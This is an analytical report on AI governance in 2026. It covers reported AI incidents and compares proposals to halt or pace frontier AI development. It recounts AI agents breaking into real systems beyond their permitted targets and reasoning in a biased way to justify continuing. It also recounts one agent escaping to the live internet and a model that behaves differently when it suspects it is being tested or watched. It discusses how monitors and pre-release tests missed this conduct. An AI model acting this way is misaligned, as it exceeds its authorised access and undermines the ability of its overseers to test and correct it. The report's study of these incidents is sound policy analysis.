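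At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in its September assessment, after its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the system was real made Mythos 5 more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, favouring whatever justified continuing. But it also found that each model had worked alone on the task it was given, and that none had tried to hide what it had done.

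In July, Anthropic offered the kind of reassuring explanation that campaigners predict, a badly configured test, but withdrew it about six weeks later. Anthropic could do something close to rerunning the events with one factor changed, which air crash investigators cannot do with a flight. This is some evidence that people can resolve ambiguous AI incidents, at least when the developer has complete records and is willing to publish its findings.

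According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic responded to the incidents by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly pausing its own tests, and stopping the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a system that blocks suspicious actions as they happen and set new rules for outside testers. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed. Anthropic also signed an agreement for an independent investigation with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and called on the industry to adopt a verifiable way to pace development together "as soon as possible".

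### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which takes its timeline from documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, assigned to research medical spending. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

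OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff read the email the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

Other warnings also arrived late. An OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters published the story. Such delays can make a warning fail the timely condition even if the event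 happens early enough to act on, because governments cannot act until they hear of it. In these cases, the company at fault had the most information and the most to lose by sharing it.

Australia responded with a taskforce, a rapid review and, on 10 November, a plan for an AI safety regulator. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country, with financial penalties and a duty to report misaligned behaviour quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese presented the plan as a way to shape AI and still gain its benefits. The standards would govern how companies secure frontier models and report failures, but would not stop anyone from building more powerful models.

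### A resignation that people noticed

Jacob Coxon, who announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". No AI system had done anything new, but the group behind the eight conditions lists a wave of departures and public warnings by AI researchers as a possible warning shot.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the reaction to Coxon's post with earlier cases. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. The Lemoine effect, in which people care less each time they hear the same alarm, would predict that decline, but Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed him, and Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to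 leave the company* (2026) established that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, which made it harder to call his warning a sales pitch.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. The public had already turned against the industry over data centres, so people were ready to hear the warning. The warning may also have spread through an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief gaining plausibility because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon is right. Campaigners also cannot count on the next warning spreading in the same way.

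Politicians in both main American parties and in Britain responded within about two days. Senator Sanders had proposed his ban five days before the resignation, and he and Casar published their bill two weeks after it. Neither the British nor the American bill for a ban has become law.

### How the three events score

All three events happened, which settles the first condition. The other seven give a mixed result.

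| Condition | Claude's break-ins | Medicare breach | Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Yes, but the public heard of one about eight months later | Yes, but the public heard three months later | Yes |
| Visceral | Weakly: nobody was hurt | Partly: a health website, but no sign of access to patients' records | Yes |
| Sudden | Partly: disclosures came in stages | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes, even to Anthropic | Yes, the first case in Australia | Partly: others had said the same |
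| Attributed to AI | Yes, after Anthropic changed its account | Yes | The warning was about AI, but no AI caused it |
| Backlash | Calls to pace development | Demand for regulation | Calls for a ban |
| Ready response | Proposals for pacing | Plans for AI laws | Bills for a ban |

The resignation did no physical harm, yet it came closest to producing the response campaigners want. That counts against the common assumption that only a disaster can move governments. It also shows that an incident can meet some of the conditions without meeting others, because a personal story made the danger vivid in a way that a technical report about PyPI did not.

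The backlash column depends on what one expects people to oppose. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, highlighted the opportunities of AI agents as well as their risks. This fits the forecast that governments will respond to AI-enabled attacks partly with more AI. In the other two cases, people were angry at AI companies, but only some demanded that the companies stop.

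### Weeks of caution and no halt

OpenAI's response went furthest. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company's largest planned run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

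These measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run more simulated attacks on the system. It lifted the pause on 1 October.

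Advocates of a halt see OpenAI pausing for days or weeks, fixing the particular gap and resuming. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided for itself when the conditions for restarting had been met, and that it told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, noted that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. A pause by one company also does not restrain the others, and President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" the same week. In this view, people understood the incidents as warnings, but governments still let development continue.

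Critics of the campaigns can read the same months as evidence that the existing system works. The incidents came while models were still too weak to do lasting harm. Anthropic searched for them itself, widening the search to about 481 million records, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave up training time to repair their controls. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom called OpenAI's August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Newer models also behaved better in Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

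Barnett and his colleagues would see this as ordinary engineering, in which developers find a fault and reduce it. The improvement is substantial, but 30% is a high rate for an action that Anthropic calls severely harmful, and OpenAI's September incident shows that a fix can miss a related gap. The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that nobody would notice or respond. They fit the forecast that responses would be partial, because companies mostly treated the incidents as containment problems they could fix without stopping development.

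### Whether tests would reveal the danger

The case for waiting is much stronger if tests can find a dangerous tendency before it causes an incident. In 2026 they did not, and Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. It has since added one to cover this failure, and it expects that other gaps remain.

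Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes the problem harder. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test would falsely reassure its testers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, when questioned about its break-in, was more willing to admit possible harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see its replies.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, but Anthropic was cautious about how far that result applies to the real world. It regards building tests that represent how a model behaves in use as an unsolved research problem.

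In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their results might overstate the danger. However, Mythos 5 had said the same thing while attacking real systems. Testers therefore cannot tell from such a statement whether a model would stop if the systems were real.

Monitoring might catch what tests miss. When Anthropic checked its monitors against the break-ins, the new ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Another set, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The agreement with METR provided for an outside check, at first for eight weeks, with access to records from beyond the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who could share confidential information.

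Both sides can use these findings. Anthropic published its own models' faults and agreed to let outsiders examine them, which supports those who think there is time to learn. But it also judged the incidents to be more severe cases of the biased reasoning and recklessness it had already described in earlier models, not a new kind of misalignment. It therefore knew of both faults and still did not foresee how much harm they could do. If tests cannot show when a known fault becomes dangerous, a developer could pass that point without knowing. This version of the campaigners' argument relies on evidence about existing models and requires no assumption about superintelligence.

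### Preparing for a warning shot

Campaigners can do most about the eighth condition, a ready response. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a shock to favour people who have prepared, and the events of 2026 support this. In June, before it had disclosed any break-in, Anthropic called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing development. Expert reactions that Scimex (2026) published in mid-July show that Australia's government was already working on AI policy before it heard about the Medicare breach. Campaigners for a halt had also drafted proposals, including the bill ControlAI wrote for a British MP.

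Besides drafting laws, advocates could ask officials and sceptics to write down, before anything happens, which event would change their minds and what they would then support. They could also line up technical experts to establish the cause of an incident while the public is still paying attention, which would help with the ambiguity that Gwern and Elmore describe. This preparation is most valuable if the response to a shock is not already settled, because a prepared group can then influence it.

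An AI incident could easily work against campaigners. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 convinced Americans that they had fallen behind, and the US government spent heavily on science and education to catch up. An incident that shows how powerful AI has become could have the same effect on a government that worries more about China than about losing control of AI. Trump gave America's lead over China as his reason for refusing to slow down.

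Preparing for disasters also gives people reasons to exaggerate them. A group with a bill ready will be tempted to treat an ambiguous incident as the one it was waiting for, and any false alarms it raises will help produce the indifference that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. Advance commitments reduce this danger only if they bind campaigners too, by having them say which incidents would not justify a ban.

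AI companies are also preparing for the next incident. OpenAI has promised to work for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". When an incident comes, officials looking for a ready-made policy will find the companies' plans for pacing development alongside the campaigners' bills for a ban.

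## Whether to stop now or wait for a trigger

The AI companies that paused training in 2026 and the campaigners who want a ban both accept that development may have to stop at some point, but they disagree about when. MIRI's governance researchers make their most detailed case for stopping early in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement with commentary. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and some AI research until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

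### Why MIRI would not wait

Researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Developers decide how much computation to spend on a training run and learn what the model can do by testing it afterwards. A government that wanted to stop just short of the danger would need to know where it begins. Since nobody knows, Scher and colleagues want governments to set cautious limits rather than risk overshooting.

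This argument shows that a limit needs a margin of safety, but not how wide the margin should be. If the danger is far off, a cautious limit could hold back useful AI for years without preventing any harm. MIRI accepts that risk because governments can later raise a limit that proves too low but can't reverse an extinction.

MIRI also wants to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. A ban on new training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists, so governments would also have to control inference, the running of finished models. Scher and colleagues expect such controls to be more invasive. A model that could do much of the work of AI research might also find algorithms efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware. The agreement they propose therefore aims to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

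Part of that deadline may already have passed. By the summer of 2026, some models could break into real organisations' computers, and a limit on future training would not remove those models.

Delay also lets AI chips spread to more places, where inspectors would have to find them. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they see what superintelligence would mean for their power. A halt would also become harder to enforce as developers need less computing power to get the same result.

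One advantage of waiting, for supporters of a halt, is that governments may become more willing to agree. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Scher therefore propose that governments first build MIRI's "off switch" and use it when they have the political will. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want the world to be able to carry one out.

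### A 10% chance of extinction

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction far above 10%, but the case for the draft agreement does not depend on their figure. Scher and colleagues argue that 10% is enough to justify a halt, because governments already impose strict safeguards against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

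The 10% figure comes from expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These are personal judgements, and some cover disasters short of extinction.

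The comparison shows that governments tolerate much less danger in other industries. To justify a halt, MIRI also has to show that it would remove a good part of the risk and be worth its downsides. If a halt had a one-in-ten chance of holding, it would cut a 10% risk by one percentage point.

### What waiting depends on

A small model, the writer's own illustration, helps to compare the options. Its numbers are assumptions, not estimates. Suppose that governments do nothing until a warning comes. Waiting then succeeds only if a warning comes, people recognise it, governments act on it, and enough time remains for their action to work. The chance that waiting succeeds is the product of these four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

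| | Pessimistic | Pessimistic, after an early campaign | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning comes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| People recognise it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Governments act on it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Enough time remains | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Waiting works | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| What remains of a 10% extinction risk | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Even the pessimist in this model thinks a warning is likely, but on the pessimist's numbers waiting fails nine times out of ten, because three further steps could each go wrong. The optimist thinks each step will probably succeed but is still left with a risk of about 3%. For someone who starts from MIRI's 90% risk, the remaining risk is 81% on the pessimistic numbers and 28% on the optimistic ones. This helps explain why MIRI's leaders reject a plan that might satisfy someone who starts at 10%.

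A campaign could reduce the risk without winning a halt, as the middle column shows. If campaigners explain the danger in advance and have laws ready, people are more likely to recognise a warning and governments are more likely to act on it. Raising those two factors from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the remaining risk by about a quarter. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about both factors, but it is mixed.

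By the same arithmetic, if governments have a probability H of adopting a halt now and keeping to it, a 10% risk falls to 10% × (1 − H). An immediate halt therefore beats waiting only if H is above 0.10 on the pessimistic numbers, or above 0.69 on the optimistic ones. Someone who thinks an immediate halt is politically hopeless and that warnings usually work has a good reason to prefer waiting. But governments that refuse to stop now could still stop after a warning, so asking early lowers the chance of a later halt only if it uses up credibility or goodwill.

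The model leaves out the benefits people would forgo during a halt and the harm a halt might do, for instance through surveillance or a conflict over cheating. It also leaves out false alarms, in which governments stop for a danger that never existed. It treats the risk as fixed, although safety research might reduce it in the meantime and other dangers might grow. McAleese (2022) notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could itself reduce other threats, such as those from synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk of extinction only if AI accounts for a large share of it.

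### The cost to people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, has made the most detailed case against a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition deciding whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He considers only what would be best for people alive now.

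His simplest version compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, they might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

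If a delay would make the launch safer, accepting a risk of that size would be foolish. Bostrom therefore adds time to the model, with safety research reducing the risk at a constant rate. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[ p (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

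With a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives no delay. At that starting risk, delay is worthwhile only if research cuts the risk by more than about 20% a year, and if research halves the risk every year, the best delay is about a year and a half. With MIRI's 90% risk, also falling by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of about 15 years. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and MIRI is therefore about the size of the risk and how quickly research can reduce it. Bostrom's model supports never launching if the risk is extremely high and research makes almost no progress.

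How long to wait at a 10% risk also depends on the death rate. The formula spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining 40 years, so 2.5% of them die each year from the start. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 1% of the world's population a year, because most people are still some way from old age. At that lower rate, the formula gives a delay of between four and five years for a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year. The case for immediate launch is therefore weaker than it looks, but the case against waiting for decades still holds.

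Other objections concern what Bostrom counts. In a footnote, he allows that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simplest version of his model, killing 97% of people for certain would then be worthwhile if the survivors could live for more than 1,400 years, a trade most people would reject. Bostrom's earlier work, which counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as largely an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not imply any particular policy.

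Counting future generations does not always favour a long delay either. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the one-off risk of launching AI against the risk of extinction from other causes, which accumulates while humanity waits. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement is no higher than the rate at which this background risk accumulates. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

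MIRI concedes that a halt would forgo valuable AI. Scher and colleagues reply that their agreement would let people keep using existing models and developing safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. That would preserve many of the medical and economic gains available from narrow AI, but not the cures that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. MIRI's only answer on those cures is that a dead population would not benefit from them.

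### Safety research on stronger models

Critics also argue that an early halt would stop safety research just before it became most productive. Bostrom divides the time before launch into a period before AGI is available and a deliberate pause afterwards. In the first period, researchers study weaker models and guess which of their methods will still work later. Once AGI exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for a year or so, and then diminishing returns.

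Under those assumptions, the best pause usually comes after AGI exists and lasts for months or a few years. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, speeding up beforehand is worthwhile because it brings the productive period sooner. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conflicts with the draft agreement, which would stop before AGI.

The disagreement depends on whether AI can do alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Automating that research was the goal of a team that OpenAI disbanded in 2024, and it is a main aim of Anthropic's alignment researchers. Scher and colleagues allow that this might work if developers had a detailed plan and were much more careful than they are today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. Early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and a stronger system would have a better chance but would also be more likely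 to cause a catastrophe if misaligned.

Scher and colleagues also doubt that people could trust AIs to do alignment research. Either the AI would already have to be aligned, or its developers would have to get useful work from it despite its wrong goals. The second approach, known as AI control, involves restricting and monitoring a model on the assumption that it may be working against its developers. Scher and colleagues think neither condition is likely to hold and that it would be hard to justify confidence in either.

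People who favour a slower advance over a full stop are more hopeful about AI control. They argue that safety research needs capable models and plenty of computing power as well as time, and that a ban on AI research would slow alignment work too. MIRI's supporters reply that the body running a halt could approve safety experiments that needed more computing power. This would help researchers experiment on existing models, but it would not help if the useful lessons came only from models the halt had prevented.

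Bostrom's argument requires developers to move quickly towards AGI and then stop when the system is most valuable and rivals are close behind, a practical weakness he recognises. He says any developer's current lead is a few months, which is barely enough for the pause that comes out best in his models.

### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is computing power that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year. After a five-year pause, there would be 32 times as much computing power as at the start. Developers could then use the whole increase at once, whereas without the pause they would have used it in steps and learned something from each new model.

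Better algorithms could make the jump larger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Five years at that rate would multiply the effect of the extra chips by about 240. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that the world would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

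Scher and colleagues do not list overhang among the objections to their agreement, but parts of the agreement would reduce it. The agreement restricts research into better algorithms, so less algorithmic progress would accumulate. It does less about chips. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would give the world a decade or more of warning if a country broke the agreement, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep both so that people could keep using current models safely. Inspectors would at least know where the chips were, and the coalition could raise the training limit gradually.

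That reply works for a halt that ends in an orderly way, but if the agreement collapsed, every country with chips could start large training runs at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which a rival would at first need 12 months to catch up. That time shrinks as computing power accumulates during the pause, which leaves the other side less time to respond if someone breaks the agreement.

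A pause that began after AGI would also build up an overhang, so the overhang objection applies more to long pauses than to early ones. It still gives critics a reason to save a short pause for when it would help most.

### Lost credibility and careless rivals

Bostrom describes two ways early warnings could backfire. Governments might pause too soon, see no danger, and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Or they might ignore the warnings, and the people who gave them would look foolish if no catastrophe followed. Even if the true chance of catastrophe were 10%, those people would appear to have been wrong nine times out of ten.

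Scher and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but their argument about prediction implies a reply. If nobody can tell where the danger begins, a limit that is certain not to be too late will probably be too early. Events since 2023 are somewhat reassuring. An open letter that year asked laboratories to stop at the level of GPT-4, and they went far beyond it without catastrophe. That could have discredited the campaigns, yet a warning about extinction reached its largest audience three years later, and legislators then introduced bills for a ban. This is only one case, and nobody has yet imposed a halt that turned out to be unnecessary, which could cause much more resentment than a letter that laboratories ignored.

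MIRI and its critics agree most on the objection about less careful developers. Bostrom expects a badly enforced pause to push AI work underground or to less cooperative states, and a national security exemption to move it into the military. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

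*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the length of a useful pause with a developer's lead. A useful pause has to start before the risk passes an agreed maximum, last long enough for safety research to keep the risk below that maximum after work resumes, and end before a rival overtakes. In the paper's scenario, even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, but the leader is only 12 months ahead. The results depend on assumed rates of safety progress, but they fit MIRI's view that no leader can gain enough time on its own.

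MIRI answers this objection by proposing a global halt, which raises the question of whether governments could enforce one everywhere, and for how long. Bostrom fears that a regime strong enough to do so might become oppressive or turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement could aid authoritarian governments, but they consider the present course worse because it might give between one and ten people control of a superintelligence.

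### A treaty with a trigger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first proposed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024 and published a fuller version in 2025. Countries would set a compute threshold, and developers training models above it would have to accept strict oversight. Auditors would check the models, the developers' information security and how the companies were run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The United States and China would both have to join.

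The treaty is designed to raise two of the four factors in the model. Safety institutes would be responsible for recognising danger, and countries would agree in advance to act on their findings. The treaty would also let people keep most of the benefits of AI until a pause was necessary. In the 2024 version, the Observatory suggested that developers could continue with more general models if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which it compared to the standard for nuclear reactors.

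No existing test can measure a risk that small. Bostrom's model of safety testing shows the difficulty, although he is more optimistic than MIRI about delay. In his model, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time, so it would pass three tests 73% of the time. Such tests can tell a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing still improves the outcome in the model if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

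A treaty could reduce this weakness by requiring developers to prove a model safe instead of requiring institutes to prove it dangerous. The 2024 version comes close to that, but a demand for 0.002% would then amount to a halt until someone invented a much better test. A looser demand would let development continue under uncertainty, which MIRI objects to.

### A slower route to superintelligence

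In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described a disastrous race, published a plan for avoiding one. *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, would put off superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would advance gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who defended MIRI's predictions against the charge that they were untestable, co-wrote the plan.

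Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would give both countries time to gain confidence in their systems without fearing that the other was racing ahead. Openness could also make warnings easier to recognise, because more people would see the evidence.

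The MIRI agreement would restrict research on better algorithms, whereas Plan A would publish it and encourage companies to make progress mainly through larger training runs, which governments can control more easily than ideas. Plan A's supporters argue that companies would have less reason to look for new algorithms if they could not keep them secret. Critics worry that someone would publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which no agreement about large data centres would cover.

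The plan's supporters also expect a long global halt to break down eventually, as such agreements often did in their war games. They would therefore use the years gained to do safety research with the strongest models they could control. If they found no safe way forward, some of them would favour a longer stop. MIRI's supporters think an AI able to do the hard parts of that research would already be too dangerous.

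Plan A is meant to give up fewer benefits than a halt. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and that people who want the growth and abundance AI could bring need to avoid the risks. That hope assumes that AI will become able to automate much of the economy and that people will keep it under control, so anyone who doubts either assumption has less reason to share it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the plan as a wish list and not a prediction, and concedes that governments may not listen.

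### Limits that rise with safeguards

OpenAI made its own proposal in November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability.

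This would shift the burden of proof to developers. They would have to stop at each limit unless they showed they were ready to go on, so nobody would need to wait for an accident or recognise a warning. But the proposal assumes that companies will build AI more capable than people, which would already be superintelligence under MIRI's definition. It also relies on an agreement among companies and on someone to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

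Any such limit needs a way to measure models, and a week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. Researchers often use an equivalent quantity called loss, the logarithm of perplexity.

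Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computation misses. If developers find a better algorithm, they can train a stronger model with the same number of FLOP, and its perplexity should fall. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a much better guide than computation alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure for pacing.

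Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that laboratories need some way to pace development, above all to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model, and a limit on loss would push developers to do so. He wrote that a complete system for pacing development would need to mitigate such drawbacks.

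Kaplan's objections do not rule out Pachocki's approach, because Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements. But they show how hard it is to choose a number for a trigger or a limit. Campaigners who want to halt large training runs face a similar difficulty with a limit on FLOP, because FLOP doesn't measure what a model can do either.

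## What the proposals would prohibit and when they would lift it

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a law against one has to describe something that no court or inspector has seen. The main proposals therefore prohibit things that people can observe now and that seem to lead to superintelligence. PauseAI and MIRI rely mostly on limits to the size of training runs, and MIRI adds limits on research. The British and American bills of September 2026 list dangerous abilities. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is a single sentence and names no measurable substitute for superintelligence.

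| | What it forbids | How it draws the line | Whom it binds | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's proposal (2024) | Training general models more powerful than GPT-4 | 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP, or expected ability above GPT-4's | All UN member states, by treaty | A guarantee of safety, and democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
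| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for further training of old ones | Member states, led by the United States and China | Agreement between the leading governments that the dangers are under control |
| UK bill (2026) | Superintelligence, improving certain dangerous skills, automating AI research | Threat to national security, and a list of skills | Anyone doing a substantial part of the work in the UK, including the government | Repeal |
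| US bill (2026) | Superintelligence and its precursors; advanced AI development for a time | Comparison with human ability, and six listed traits | People and companies under US law | For the ban, repeal; for the pause, rules from a new federal department |

### Defining something nobody has built

In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues define a superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is narrower than MIRI's usual definition because it excludes an AI that surpassed people at every mental task but could not wipe them out. Inspectors could not safely test whether an AI meets the definition, so the draft presumes that any AI development that breaks the agreement's limits without permission is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors would then need to establish only that a developer had exceeded a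 limit, whatever the developer intended.

The British bill defines superintelligence by its threat to the state. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft of the text that Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The damage must come from the system's ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law quotes almost identical wording from the bill as introduced. The definition does not require the system to be more intelligent than people or to act on its own, so it might cover a fleet of AI-guided drones under a hostile commander, which few people would call a superintelligence.

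Sobel and ControlAI used a different definition in an amendment to a separate cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the definition covers systems that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be capable of all three without human help, a stricter test than the one in the superintelligence bill.

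The American definition may have changed between the bill's announcement and its publication. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covered AGI and any system that could easily be modified to reach it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report on the bill as unveiled on 23 September, describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The later wording might not cover AGI, but this may matter little in practice. The bill also bans precursors, and an AGI would almost certainly have at least one of the precursor traits it lists.

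### Limits on the size of a training run

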